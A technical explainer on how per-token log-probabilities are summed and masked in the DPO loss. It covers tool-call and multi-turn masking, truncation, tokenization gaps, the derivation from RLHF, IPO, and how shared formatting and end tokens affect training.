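In a longer conversation, the pair is usually two versions of the last reply. The earlier assistant turns belong to the prompt, even if the same model wrote them. Scoring them, like scoring the user's question, adds terms that cancel in the summed margin but not in an average. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a trainer may want the model to learn from every reply. TRL has an option to score all assistant messages, which requires a template that marks where the model's text begins and ends.

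The chosen and rejected conversations can also diverge before the last reply. Suppose the user answers "Thanks!" to the chosen reply and "That isn't what I asked" to the rejected one, and each conversation then continues. The user's messages differ, so their terms no longer cancel. If the mask includes those messages, the margin partly measures how well the policy predicts them.

The same problem arises when a model uses tools. Suppose it writes a tool call a₁, receives an output o, and writes an answer a₂. By the chain rule, the probability of the exchange is

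π(a₁ | x) × T(o | a₁) × π(a₂ | x, a₁, o),

where T is the probability that the tool returns o. The tool responds to a given call in the same way whichever model made it, so T cancels when the reference model's log-probability is subtracted from the policy's. Only the two parts that the model wrote remain in the log-ratio.

If the mask includes the tool's output, the program replaces T with the probability each model assigns to that text, and these probabilities don't cancel. An output of 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.02 adds 20 to the total. At β = 0.1, that adds 2 to the margin, enough to reduce a pair's loss from 0.693 to 0.127 without any change in what the model writes. Training would also push the policy to assign higher probability to tool outputs in chosen conversations and lower probability to those in rejected ones.

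*Agentic RL* recommends building the mask during the conversation. The program appends each piece of text to a single list of tokens and records whether the model wrote it. This works only if adding a tool result doesn't change how the template formats earlier text. Hugging Face found that 18 of 19 model families met this condition. The exception, Qwen3, puts an empty reasoning block in the last assistant turn and removes it once a tool result follows.

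Some agents rewrite their history, for example by replacing old turns with a summary. The model then continues from a context that it never produced as a whole. For reinforcement learning, Hugging Face handles this by treating everything up to the last rewrite as prompt and scoring only what follows. The same mask works for DPO, but it sometimes leaves only a few hundred scored tokens out of tens of thousands.

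### Truncation

A limit on sequence length mostly truncates long answers. At TRL's default limit of 1,024 tokens, a 400-token prompt leaves room for 624 response tokens. A chosen answer of 300 tokens fits, but a rejected answer of 900 tokens loses its last 276, including the end token. At an average of −0.7 per token, the rejected answer's summed log-probability is about −437 instead of −630. Its log-ratio also covers only the remaining tokens.

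The cut also makes training on when to stop one-sided if it removes the end token from only one of the two responses. DPO pushes up the tokens of the chosen response and pushes down those of the rejected one. If only the rejected response loses its end token, the policy is trained to stop where the chosen response stops, but not to avoid stopping where the rejected one did. If only the chosen response loses its end token, the loss pushes down the end token of the rejected response, which is the shorter one, without pushing up another. This favours longer responses.

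If the prompt is longer than the limit, truncation removes both responses. All the mask values are then 0, so the margin is 0, and the pair's loss stays at 0.693 throughout training and contributes no gradient. Averaging the log-probability over the response tokens would require division by zero.

Older versions of TRL shortened the prompt first and cut the responses only if the sequence was still too long. This keeps more end tokens, but it changes the question that the response answers. The 2025 tests use separate limits for prompt and response. In one test, the response " blue" has two tokens, the word and the end token, and a limit of one removes the end token the program just added. Adding the end token after the cut would not help, because the sum would then include the low log-probability of stopping mid-sentence.

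Raising the limit avoids all these errors but uses more memory. Dropping the affected pairs also keeps the sums correct, but the answers it removes are mostly long. Khorasani and colleagues leave out truncated pairs in the stage of their method that uses log-ratios to estimate a separate scale for each prompt.

### One string, many tokenizations

Even with the right mask, the sum is the log-probability of only one way of dividing the response into tokens. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". A model can write the string "cab" as one token, as "ca" and "b", as "c" and "ab", or as three single letters. The probability of the string is the total probability of these four tokenizations.

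The tokenizer always divides a given string the same way. This division is called the canonical tokenization, and the usual sum is the log-probability of this division alone. The other divisions can only add probability, so the sum is a lower bound on the log-probability of the string. If the canonical tokenization of "cab" has probability 0.200 and the other three divisions have a combined probability of 0.002, the usual sum is −1.609 and the log-probability of the string is −1.599.

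Adding up the probabilities of all possible tokenizations is impractical for real text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to tokenize their paper's abstract with Llama 2's vocabulary. They prove that computing the exact total is #P-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Researchers instead estimate the total by importance sampling. They draw tokenizations from a distribution that is easier to handle, divide each one's probability under the model by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

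*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) applied this method to models trained on English and German news. Including other tokenizations barely changed perplexity on similar news text, but lowered it by up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts and up to 0.9% on German web pages. Lowering per-word perplexity by 1.9% raises the log-probability by about 0.019 per word, or 3.8 for a text of 200 words.

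Chirkova and colleagues tested two models with more widely used tokenizers, GPT-2 and BLOOM. The gap was usually below 0.5% of the log-probability.

| Text | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% |
| English news | GPT-2 | 0.30% |
| English Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% |
| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.98% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% |
| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.56% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% |

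Long and rare words seem to account for much of the gap. Because the sums are large, even these small percentages can be large differences. For 1,200 characters of Wikipedia text, 0.45% is about 4.2, which is larger than many log-ratios early in DPO training.

Geh and colleagues found an even smaller gap for short question-answering texts, where the estimated total was usually indistinguishable from the canonical probability. They also found extreme exceptions, such as the string "Hypnopaturist", whose canonical tokenization had only 0.04% of the probability while another had 99.48%. For this string, summing the log-probabilities of the canonical tokens gives a value 7.8 nats below the string's total log-probability.

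The estimates may be too low. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, report that importance sampling often substantially underestimates the total probability, although they agree that the canonical tokenization accounts for most of it. They instead add up the probabilities of distinct tokenizations that differ only slightly from the canonical one. This sum is a lower bound on the total, and adding more tokenizations can only raise it.

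For DPO, the gap matters only if it differs between the policy and the reference model. Let s be the canonical tokenization's share of the string's probability under the policy, and s_ref its share under the reference model. Then

log-ratio of the string = log-ratio of the tokens − (log s − log s_ref).

At the start of training, the two shares are equal, so the correction is 0. It stays at 0 if training doesn't change the share, even when the gap is several units. We can also define a response in DPO as a sequence of tokens instead of a string, and then the usual sum is exact.

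A model may generate a response using a non-canonical division into tokens. Geh and colleagues found that this happens more often as generated text gets longer, mostly in code and languages other than English. If the dataset stores only the text, the original division is lost, and tokenizing the text again produces a sequence that the model did not write, possibly with a much lower log-probability. Hugging Face's rule for reinforcement learning is to keep the original tokens and never encode decoded text again. DPO does not depend on this rule because it can learn from responses of any origin, but storing the tokens ensures that the log-probability is computed for the sequence the model produced.

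## How the sums enter the DPO loss

DPO combines the four response log-probabilities of a preference pair into one number, −log σ(margin), and trains the policy to reduce it. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a reward model to score responses, then trains the policy to write responses that score well. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model.

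### Reward with a KL penalty

A reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. A learned reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, so a policy that maximized reward alone could drift towards strange text with mistakenly high scores. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt, the policy should maximize

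average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over the responses that the policy writes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

The sum runs over all possible responses. The expression in brackets is the log-ratio of a response, so the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the policy. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

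Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and only two answers are possible. The reference model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" a probability of 0.4. The reward is 0 for "Lyon" and 1 for "Paris", and β is 1. A policy that copies the reference model has an average reward of 0.4 and no penalty, for a total of 0.4. A policy that always answers "Paris" has a reward of 1, but its penalty is log(1/0.4), or 0.916, which leaves a total of 0.084. The best policy answers "Paris" with probability 0.644, for a total of 0.523.

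### The optimal policy

The best policy has an exact formula. Define

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy π* takes the reference probabilities, increases those of high-reward responses, and divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × [log π*(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

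Substituting this for r(x, y) turns the quantity to maximize into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and reaches 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

In the example, Z(x) is 0.6 × e⁰ + 0.4 × e¹ = 1.687, and the optimal policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4 × 2.718/1.687 = 0.644. The logarithm of Z(x) is 0.523, which matches the best total. With β = 0.1, the penalty is much weaker, and the optimal policy answers "Paris" more than 99.99% of the time.

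This formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every response the model could write, and there are infinitely many (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024, *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*). RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. The policy writes responses, a program computes each one's reward minus β times its log-ratio, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy.

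### From preferences to the loss

People's choices between two responses contain only indirect information about rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two by assuming that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l).

Here r_w and r_l are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Amini and colleagues describe an equivalent process that adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each reward and picks the response with the higher total.

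DPO replaces each reward with the expression from the previous subsection, β times the log-ratio plus β log Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels in the difference. This leaves

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β × log-ratio of y_w − β × log-ratio of y_l) = σ(margin).

The policy in this formula is the unknown optimum. DPO replaces it with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(margin). The loss of a pair is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. The starting loss of 0.693 corresponds to a probability of one half.

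The implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, differs from the original reward by β log Z(x). In the example, the implicit rewards of "Lyon" and "Paris" under the optimal policy are −0.523 and 0.477, while the original rewards were 0 and 1. The reward for "Paris" is 1 higher than the reward for "Lyon" in both cases. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. They also prove that exactly one of the rewards that differ only by such an amount equals β times a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that a separate reward model could. However, implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because β log Z(x) varies between prompts.

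For rankings of more than two responses, Rafailov and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of each choice depends only on differences between rewards, so Z(x) cancels again.

DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite. The proof assumes the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real policy is a neural network trained on limited data.

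Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO by training GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure both reward and KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It did better than PPO even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.

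### Where the derivation requires the sum

The formula for π* gives the probability of a whole response, and the log of that probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum includes the end token because Z(x) sums over finished responses.

Replacing the sum with an average breaks the cancellation. Dividing the equation for the reward by |y| gives

r(x, y)/|y| = β × (log-ratio)/|y| + β log Z(x)/|y|.

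The last term now depends on the length of the response. Subtracting the equation for y_l from the equation for y_w leaves the term β log Z(x) × (1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|), which is zero only if the lengths are equal or log Z(x) is 0. If y_w has three tokens and y_l has five, this term is 2/15 of β log Z(x), whose value is unknown. Methods that average over tokens therefore need a different justification.

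With the sums written out, the margin is

margin = β × (sum of the chosen tokens' log-ratios) − β × (sum of the rejected tokens' log-ratios).

Each token's log-ratio compares the policy and the reference model on the same preceding text. All the log-ratios have the same coefficient, β, apart from the sign.

The next table continues the running example after some training. The reference model still gives the original probabilities, and the policy's new log-probabilities are invented. The example uses β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, although they used 0.5 for summarization.

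| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probabilities | −0.693, −0.223, −0.105 | −0.511, −0.105, −0.357, −0.223, −0.105 |
| Policy log-probabilities | −0.500, −0.200, −0.100 | −0.500, −0.100, −1.000, −0.200, −0.100 |
| Token log-ratios | 0.193, 0.023, 0.005 | 0.011, 0.005, −0.643, 0.023, 0.005 |
| Reference sum | −1.022 | −1.301 |
| Policy sum | −0.800 | −1.900 |
| Log-ratio of the response | 0.222 | −0.599 |
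| Implicit reward | 0.022 | −0.060 |

The margin is 0.022 + 0.060 = 0.082, and σ(0.082) is 0.520, so the loss is −log 0.520, or 0.653. It was 0.693 before training.

The loss has fallen only slightly because β is small, although the policy has changed a lot. It is now 3.0 times as likely to write the chosen answer as the rejected one, up from 1.3 times. For the model to assign a probability of 90% to the recorded choice, the margin must be 2.2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 22. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must then grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This would be an extreme change for three tokens, but responses of several hundred tokens can reach it with only a small shift in each token's probability.

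### What each update does

Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss most quickly, which is opposite to the gradient. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference sums are constants, so the gradient for one pair is

−β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

Each ∇ log π(y | x) is a sum of one gradient per token. An update therefore pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected response, with the same weight, β × σ(−margin). The weight depends on how well the implicit rewards already order the pair.

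| Margin | Loss | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 0.082 | 0.653 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

A pair in the wrong order gets nearly the full weight of 0.1, while a pair with a large positive margin has almost no effect. The main text of Rafailov and colleagues' paper gives the correct formula, but the derivation in its appendix swaps the two responses inside σ, which would give the largest weights to pairs already in the right order.

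The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, every update would raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, however large the margin already was. Rafailov and colleagues tried this approach, known as unlikelihood training, on summaries of Reddit posts, and the model degenerated into repeating the word "when" dozens of times. They attribute the failure to lowering probabilities without a constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce the loss further by making the rejected response less likely. In DPO, the weight shrinks as the margin grows.

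Although the tokens have equal weights, they change by different amounts. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. At the start of the running example, the first chosen token has probability 0.5 and the last has 0.9, so the gradient for the first is five times as large. Tokens that the policy already predicts confidently change very little. The model also uses the same parameters at every position, so an update for one token can change the probabilities of others.

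Identical tokens at the start of both responses have no effect. If both responses begin with "The capital of France is", those tokens follow the same text in both, so their gradients cancel exactly, as the prompt's do. The first token that differs is the first to affect training. After it, even identical words follow different text, so their gradients generally don't cancel.

### Token log-ratios as token rewards

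Because the implicit reward is a sum, β times a token's log-ratio looks like a reward for that token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out when this interpretation is valid. They treat writing as a series of decisions, one for each token. The value V of an unfinished text is the highest total, reward minus KL penalty, that a policy can expect from that point on. For the optimal policy,

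β × log-ratio of a token = reward for that token + V(text after it) − V(text before it).

In reinforcement learning, the right-hand side is called the token's advantage. It measures how much the token improves the outlook. When we add the equations for all the tokens in a response, the intermediate values cancel. The value of a finished text is 0, so the right-hand sides sum to the total reward minus V(x), the value of the prompt. V(x) equals β log Z(x), so the token-level and response-level derivations agree.

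Suppose each answer in the capital example is a city followed by an end token, and the reward arrives only with the end token. With β = 1, the value before the city is 0.523. It rises to 1 after "Paris" and falls to 0 after "Lyon". The log-ratio is therefore 0.477 for "Paris" and −0.523 for "Lyon". The log-ratio of the end token after "Paris" is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The city gets the credit because it determines the outcome, even though the reward comes later.

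We can't tell from preferences alone which token earned the reward. If the reward of 1 came at "Paris" instead of at the end token, the optimal policy and all the log-ratios would be the same. More generally, we can choose any function of the text so far that is 0 for finished responses, and add its change at each token to that token's reward. This is called potential-based shaping, and it leaves the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged. The log-ratios are thus one of many ways to divide the same total among the tokens. The equation also holds only for the optimal policy, so the log-ratios of a partly trained policy may divide the credit badly.

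Evidence from actual models is mixed on whether token rewards pick out errors. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer, they changed the salary to $250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The token rewards picked out the false details, while the rewards for the other tokens stayed similar. They show a few examples of this kind and call for a larger study. In a less favourable example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO assigned lower rewards to several wrong tokens, but the rewards were nearly uniform across the response and missed subtler differences.

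Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also tested the theory with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial responses at each step and extends them. If the token-level interpretation is right, searching for responses with a high log-probability under the trained policy amounts to searching for responses whose reward minus the KL penalty is high. With five beams, the policy's win rate against the preferred summaries in the dataset rose by 10–15% over ordinary generation, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the answers became much longer and the win rate fell. The initial gain fits the theory, but beam search can also improve the output of models without preference training.

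Token rewards also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) found that the tokens with the largest rewards early in training often differed from those at the end. Rewards varied more at positions where the reference model's next-token predictions were uncertain. Earlier work had found that DPO's token rewards can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the early stages of training.

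They then used the token rewards to give some tokens more weight in the loss. For Llama 3 8B with one set of preference labels, fixed token weights raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, only from 40.8% to 41.2%. Weights that changed during training raised it to 50.6%, although the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Token rewards may therefore contain useful information, but the DPO derivation no longer holds exactly when the weights are unequal. Unequal weights amount to a separate β for each token, so each position has its own normalizing term. These terms depend on the preceding text, so they generally don't cancel once the two responses diverge.

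### A difference of differences

The margin can also be written as

β × {[log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]}.

The first bracket is the gap between the policy's two sums, and the second is the gap between the reference model's two sums. Some other losses, such as SLiC-HF, leave out the second bracket and compare only the policy's sums. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF.

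Adding the same amount to both of the policy's sums leaves the DPO loss unchanged. In the running example, the following policies all have a gap of 1.1 between their sums, so they have the same loss.

| Policy sums (chosen, rejected) | Probability of the chosen answer | Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.800, −1.900 | 0.449 | 0.222, −0.599 | 0.653 |
| −1.022, −2.122 | 0.360 | 0.000, −0.820 | 0.653 |
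| −3.000, −4.100 | 0.050 | −1.978, −2.799 | 0.653 |

The reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.360. The first policy raises it, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third cuts it to 0.050. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, whose quality the loss doesn't measure. The probability of the chosen response can therefore fall during training while the loss improves. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, that DPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model.

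The derivation yields a unique optimum because it assumes comparisons that cover every possible response. A real dataset usually has one pair per prompt, and many policies fit that pair equally well.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the reference sums are −210 for the chosen response and −200 for the rejected one. After training, the policy's sums are −206 and −201. The log-ratios are 4 and −1, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The policy is still about 150 times as likely to generate the rejected response, because the reference model gave it a much higher probability.

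### The same difference with a fixed target

Azar and colleagues argue that DPO can let the policy move too far from the reference model. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of 0, however large β is. Real datasets often look unanimous because each pair has only one label, so a response that 80% of people would choose can be recorded as preferred 100% of the time. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because, in practice, its reward models don't fit such labels perfectly, which keeps the rewards finite.

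Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats another one, which can never exceed 1. The resulting loss uses the same difference between log-ratios as DPO. With h for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, so that the DPO margin is βh, the IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

The constant τ plays the role of β, and a larger τ holds the policy closer to the reference model. The target of 1/(2τ) comes from using each pair in both orders. The chosen response against the rejected one counts as a win, with a target of 1/τ, and the reverse counts as a loss, with a target of 0. The average of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these two targets.

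In the running example, h is 0.820. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the IPO loss has fallen from 25 at the start to 17.5. The IPO gradient contains the same difference as in DPO, ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x), but with a different weight. In the next table, an update widens the gap between the two responses if the weight is positive and narrows it if the weight is negative. The two losses have different scales, so the weights are comparable only within a column.

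| h | DPO loss | DPO weight | IPO loss | IPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.82 | 0.653 | 0.048 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.371 | 0.031 | 9 | −6 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.012 | 225 | −30 |

DPO always pushes the responses further apart, though more and more weakly. IPO stops at the target and reverses beyond it.

If the reference model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5 and the first is always preferred, the best policy under IPO chooses the first with probability σ(1/(2τ)). This is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. The best policy under DPO chooses it with probability 1 at every value of τ. Azar and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training small policies on three possible answers for 18,000 steps. The DPO policy ended up always choosing the answer that won all its comparisons, whatever the value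 of τ, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference model when τ was large.

These experiments did not involve a language model, and 18,000 steps on three answers is far more training than a typical pair gets. The labels in Rafailov and colleagues' movie-review experiment also followed the classifier's scores without noise, yet DPO achieved the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The problem Azar and colleagues describe therefore comes from fully minimizing the loss, and stopping early can avoid much of it.

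IPO's fixed target has its own drawback. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO uses the same target margin, 1/2 on DPO's scale, whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better. This strengthens the training signal for nearly equal pairs and weakens it for clear ones. Amini and colleagues instead subtract an offset from the DPO margin. The offset grows with the difference in quality, so clearer preferences require larger margins.

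IPO also inherits the reference model's preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that its target for the gap between the policy's sums is the reference model's gap plus 1/(2τ). If the reference sums are −210 for the chosen response and −200 for the rejected one, and τ = 0.1, the target gap is −10 + 5 = −5. A policy that reaches this target has an IPO loss of 0 but is about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. For this pair, τ would have to be below 0.05 for the policy that minimizes the loss to give the chosen response the higher probability.

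## How formatting tokens affect the comparison

DPO raises the probability of every token in the chosen response and lowers the probability of every token in the rejected one, but many tokens occur in both. Most of these are common words, punctuation marks and formatting. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted them in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. They found that 69 vocabulary entries made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between the two responses in a pair. How such a token affects training depends mainly on whether it comes before or after the first difference between the responses.

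### Identical openings

Suppose both responses begin with the same tokens, and let A be the total log-ratio of this opening. Each opening token follows the same prompt and the same earlier tokens in both responses, so both responses' log-ratios include A and it cancels in the margin, just as the prompt's log-ratio does when the prompt is scored. This holds for any values of the policy's parameters, so the gradient of A cancels too. Training on the pair therefore has the same effect as if the opening were part of the prompt.

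*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of DPO when training models to extract information from text as JSON, a format of brackets and named fields. The two outputs in a pair often share a long opening. If the policy gives a token in that opening a low probability, DPO does not directly correct this. The probability can still change, because updates for later tokens alter parameters that also affect the opening.

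The cancellation fails if the loss averages over tokens. The opening then contributes

βA × (1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|),

which is zero only if the lengths are equal or A is 0. For a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 300, each shared opening token has a coefficient of 1/100 − 1/300 = 0.0067 before β. A token that occurs only in the chosen response has a coefficient of 0.01, so training pushes up the shared opening two thirds as hard. If the chosen response is the longer one, the sign reverses and training pushes the opening down. In a dataset where the chosen answers are usually longer, an averaged loss would thus make stock openings such as "Sure, here is" less likely, although both answers use them.

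### Identical tokens after the first difference

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The log-probabilities of the first three words cancel because the preceding text is the same in both answers. The word "sentiment" follows "positive" in one answer and "negative" in the other, so its log-probabilities generally differ and don't cancel.

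Yuan and colleagues analyse one DPO update in a simplified model. The update leaves the probability of the opening unchanged and raises the probability of "positive", but it lowers the probabilities of the later words, even in the chosen answer. To get this result, they assume that the later words are at least as predictable in the chosen answer as in the rejected one.

This happens because DPO pushes a token's logit less when the policy already predicts that token confidently. If "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative", DPO pushes its logit up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.4 in the second, before multiplying both by the same weight. The contexts are so similar that the model uses largely the same parameters for both, so the larger downward push lowers the logit in both.

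Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets using several answer formats: one word, the word followed by "sentiment", and a longer version ending in "based on my judgement". The log-probability of the chosen answer rose only in the one-word format, and it fell further with the long ending than with the short one. In the full-sentence format, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while the gradients for some of the words shared by both answers pointed in nearly the same direction. Nearly identical gradients mostly cancel in the DPO update, but the remainder can still lower the chosen answer's log-probability.

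In structured output, formatting tokens can outnumber the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct. Fodeh and colleagues found that only 13.4% of the output tokens in SciERC, a dataset for extracting information from scientific abstracts, directly determine correctness. Most of the rest are brackets, quotation marks and field names, and each one that comes after the first difference between the two responses has its own effect on the update.

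### Llama 3's header and end tokens

In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 team masked header and end tokens in both responses to prevent repeated endings and abrupt stops. The team hypothesized that these problems occurred because the loss pushes the probability of tokens common to both responses up and down at the same time.

This explanation does not work for an opening header, which cancels exactly in the summed loss, so masking it changes nothing. A header in the middle of a response may not cancel, because the text before it may differ between the two responses. This can happen when the model writes a tool call and then an answer with its own header.

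The explanation fits end tokens much better, because they are never part of the shared opening and usually come after the first difference. The next table shows the pushes on the end token's logit for three invented pairs, before the common weight is applied. The last column assumes that both contexts use exactly the same parameters.

| End-token probability, chosen | End-token probability, rejected | Push up | Push down | Net push |
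|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | +0.35 |

In the second row, the end token becomes less likely, so the model tends to run on. In the third, it becomes more likely, so the model may stop too early. The same conflict could therefore produce both faults that Meta observed, depending on which answers end less predictably.

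This conflict doesn't arise if the model can distinguish the two contexts. It can then learn to stop after a complete answer and continue after an incomplete one, and the mask removes this useful training. The conflict also doesn't arise if one response stops exactly where the other continues. The end token is then the first difference between the responses, and it is a direct alternative to the token that continues the other response.

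Meta published no comparison of training with and without the mask. It also added a likelihood term for the chosen response, so we can't tell from the final model how much the mask contributed.

Two experiments from 2026 provide indirect evidence. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models to talk with autistic children in Chinese without agreeing with their mistakes. DPO substantially lowered the probability of the end token immediately after a reference answer. The average output grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. In one example, the model corrected a child who said that excavators have wings, then repeatedly asked what type of machine it was.

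Masking all the text that the two responses shared reduced the average length to 9.3 tokens and the repetition rate to 0.45%. The share of answers that avoided agreeing with the child rose from 86.8% under plain DPO to 87.9%, only two more of the 182 test dialogues. Lai and colleagues reached 92.3% by halving the weight of shared tokens in the rejected response and doubling that of the others. These results fit Meta's account of repeated endings, but the mask covered much more than end tokens. The chosen answers were also slightly longer than the rejected ones on average, which may have encouraged longer output.

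Saini and colleagues instead masked every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the response tokens in a sample of their training data. These roughly 50 types included common words, punctuation, bold marks, line breaks and an end token. The masked tokens still served as context for later ones. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 50.4% with plain DPO to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B, and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B.

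The gain depended heavily on the size of the mask. For Llama 3 8B, masking about 25 types gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO. Masking 50 random types gave 50.2%, but this is a weak control because most token types are rare. In a separate count with Qwen's tokenizer, Saini and colleagues needed about 21,000 random types to cover as many positions as the 52 most frequent ones. They did not train a model with that random mask. Neither they nor Lai and colleagues masked the end token alone, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

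### Lists, bold text and blank lines

Visible formatting changes both the number of tokens and how predictable they are. In Markdown, the notation chatbots commonly use, a pair of asterisks on each side of a phrase makes it bold and usually adds two tokens, one for each pair. The opening pair is hard to predict because the model could have written the phrase without it, while the closing pair is easy to predict.

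Other formatting marks may not increase the number of tokens. For example, the Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for a full stop followed by a blank line, and another for a closing bold mark followed by a colon. Starting a new paragraph can therefore replace the full stop's token instead of adding one. The next word is also tokenized differently, because it no longer begins with a space.

The following table compares two versions of the same answer, with invented probabilities.

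| | Paris. | \*\*Paris\*\*. |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, with end token | 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.4, 0.95, 0.98, 0.9, 0.95 |
| Sum | −0.850 | −1.144 |
| Per-token average | −0.283 | −0.229 |

The plain version has the higher sum and the bold version has the higher average. If the bold version is the chosen one, DPO still starts with the usual loss of 0.693, because both log-ratios are 0.

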